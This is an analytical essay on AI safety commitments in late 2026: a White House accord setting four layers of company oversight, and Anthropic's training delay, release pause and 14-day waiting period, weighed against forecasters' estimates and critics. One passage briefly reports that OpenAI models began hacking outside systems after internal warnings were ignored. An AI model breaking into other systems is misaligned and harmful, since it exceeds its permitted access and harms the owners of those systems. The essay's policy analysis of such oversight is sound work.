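If one company's promise is weak, several companies could promise together. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the four layers of control that companies training and deploying frontier models should set up:

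- **Internal controls** to monitor what models can do and how well they are aligned, during training and deployment. These cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and companies should make sure that their models don't break into other systems.
- **An internal team** to check that the controls work and that the company fixes the problems found.
- **An independent outside auditor or evaluator** to assess the same controls.
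- **An independent committee of the board** to receive reports from all of them and see that the company fixes the problems.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. The text says it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law, but it creates no legal requirements. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI firms should police themselves.

As Mascellino describes them, none of the four layers specifies an AI ability that would require a company to stop, or sets a deadline for fixing a fault. In Schelling's terms, the accord also has no stated penalty. It does help with visibility, since a rival can trust a conditional promise only if somebody checks that the company is keeping it. But the auditors report to the company's own board, so competitors may learn nothing from them.

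The board committee is the layer most likely to change behaviour. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, notes that on the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Executives would find it harder to ignore independent directors who receive the internal team's reports directly, but the directors must still be willing to overrule them.

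Amodei signed the accord but told reporters it was only "a start", while David Sacks said the companies were now accepting responsibility for safety.

### Anthropic's delay of November 2026

Two months later Anthropic went further than the accord requires. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that stopping AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, but that companies need to slow down at the most dangerous stage. Amodei announced several steps, which press reports sometimes treated as one.

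| Step | What Anthropic holds back | When it ends |
|---|---|---|
| Training delay | Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, of its next model | January at the earliest, later if Anthropic isn't satisfied with its progress |
| Release pause | General release of new frontier models | When its misuse classifiers are good enough |
| Internal limit | Full use of one frontier model by its own staff | After further testing and stronger monitoring |
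| Waiting period | Use of each model that "advances the frontier" in research on making models more capable | 14 days after training |

The first three resemble the case for delaying actions that can't be undone. Anthropic wanted time to protect its next model's weights, and a theft would be permanent. According to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026), the company had already moved dozens of technical staff to work on safety and security, and was moving more than 100 others, including senior leaders, from the teams that build its models. A developer can use this kind of delay to reduce the risk itself, which it can't do while waiting for an export ruling.

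Only the waiting period has a fixed length. Anthropic decides when the others end, and the announcement gives no measure of security or alignment that would end them. The training delay doesn't seem to have come from a written trigger, although on 19 November Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) summarised a Financial Times report that Anthropic had activated part of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Amodei mentions no threshold in the paragraph announcing the delay, which is quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). He writes that the company decided to require a higher standard than it had, and that no incident prompted this.

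The waiting period is a shorter version of a rule that Amodei wants for all companies. He proposes a law that would stop them from using a much stronger model to improve later models for perhaps 60 to 90 days at first. Anthropic will try 14 days on its own. One would expect this difference from a company that would accept strict limits if its rivals had them too, but won't take on the full burden alone.

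### Are the steps too small?

Amodei calls a six-week training delay "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project instead estimated how much the delay would postpone dangerous abilities. Its median estimate was two to three days, or about one day for every two or three weeks of delay, though the group thinks its model slightly understates the effect (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues while pretraining is delayed.

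The same forecasters think the 14-day waiting period could do more. If Anthropic kept it throughout the period of rapid progress, it would delay full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks, and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. A legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. These estimates are very uncertain, and the model's assumptions favour the policy, since it applies the longer wait to every small improvement from January 2027. It is probably safer to conclude that a short pause repeated with each new model slows research more than one longer pause in training.

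The delay has purposes besides postponing dangerous abilities. If it stops a foreign intelligence service from stealing the next model, or gives Anthropic time to find a fault in its alignment methods, it will be worthwhile even if those abilities arrive no later than they would have without it. But if the security work would have finished by January anyway, or if the company could have done it alongside training, the delay gained little. Anthropic could help outsiders judge by publishing in January what it improved and how it tested the improvements.

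Lifland's objection is more basic. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, much longer than America's lead over China, so a deal with China is probably necessary. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious. This is also an argument for commitment, because a pause that requires a country to give something up is better evidence of its intentions than an essay. Amodei replies, in effect, that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and that it can be built safely. One company can't settle that disagreement by choosing a longer delay, since even a year's pause at Anthropic wouldn't bind its American rivals, let alone China.

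### Do the steps serve the company?

Nolan reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. The shares had begun trading less than two weeks earlier, as Lotz (2026) notes in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, and safety researchers were criticising the company at the time. A cynic could conclude that the delay was good publicity.

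The rise in share price is weak evidence about Anthropic's motives, because share prices move for many reasons and a company can do the right thing and profit from it. It matters more for what rivals will believe. If investors reward a delay, it costs the company little and doesn't show that the company would accept a costly one. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one group of models and would have spent the time on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that a fake pause would probably lead an employee to speak out. The outside evaluators now working inside Anthropic may be better placed to check whether the pause is real, if their agreements let them report what they find. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) identifies them as METR, SecureBio and Accenture.

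Amodei defends what he calls the "Race to the Top" by arguing that a step that benefits the company is also easier for others to copy. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. This can spread practices that burden a company little, such as publishing risk reports. It is less likely to spread a long delay, which hurts a company more than losing a few recruits.

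The strategy also works best for a company at the front, and Amodei admits that staying there speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that it therefore encourages rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety. He thinks this is a bad trade-off because, in his view, even Anthropic's standards are badly inadequate, and because Amodei concedes that a company can raise standards from second place.

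Anthropic's position on legislation mostly counts against another suspicion, that it is conceding a little early to head off regulation, as the chemical companies in the earlier study seem to have done. Amodei wants compulsory testing, powers for the government to block dangerous training and releases, and freedom for the states to go further than a federal law. He also opposes weakening companies' liability for harm. Such laws would still benefit Anthropic by imposing on its competitors costs that it already bears.

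Amodei and Lifland disagree about which law would work best. Amodei prefers to block training or deployment when safety hasn't kept up with a model's abilities, because this rewards companies for improving their safeguards. Lifland prefers to limit the computing power companies may use for AI research, because he doubts that anyone can yet judge risk well enough to avoid disputes over which models are safe. A limit on computing power leaves less to judgment and so is harder to evade, but it would slow down even a company with good safeguards. Amodei's rule adapts better to new evidence, if the officials applying it can tell good evidence from bad.
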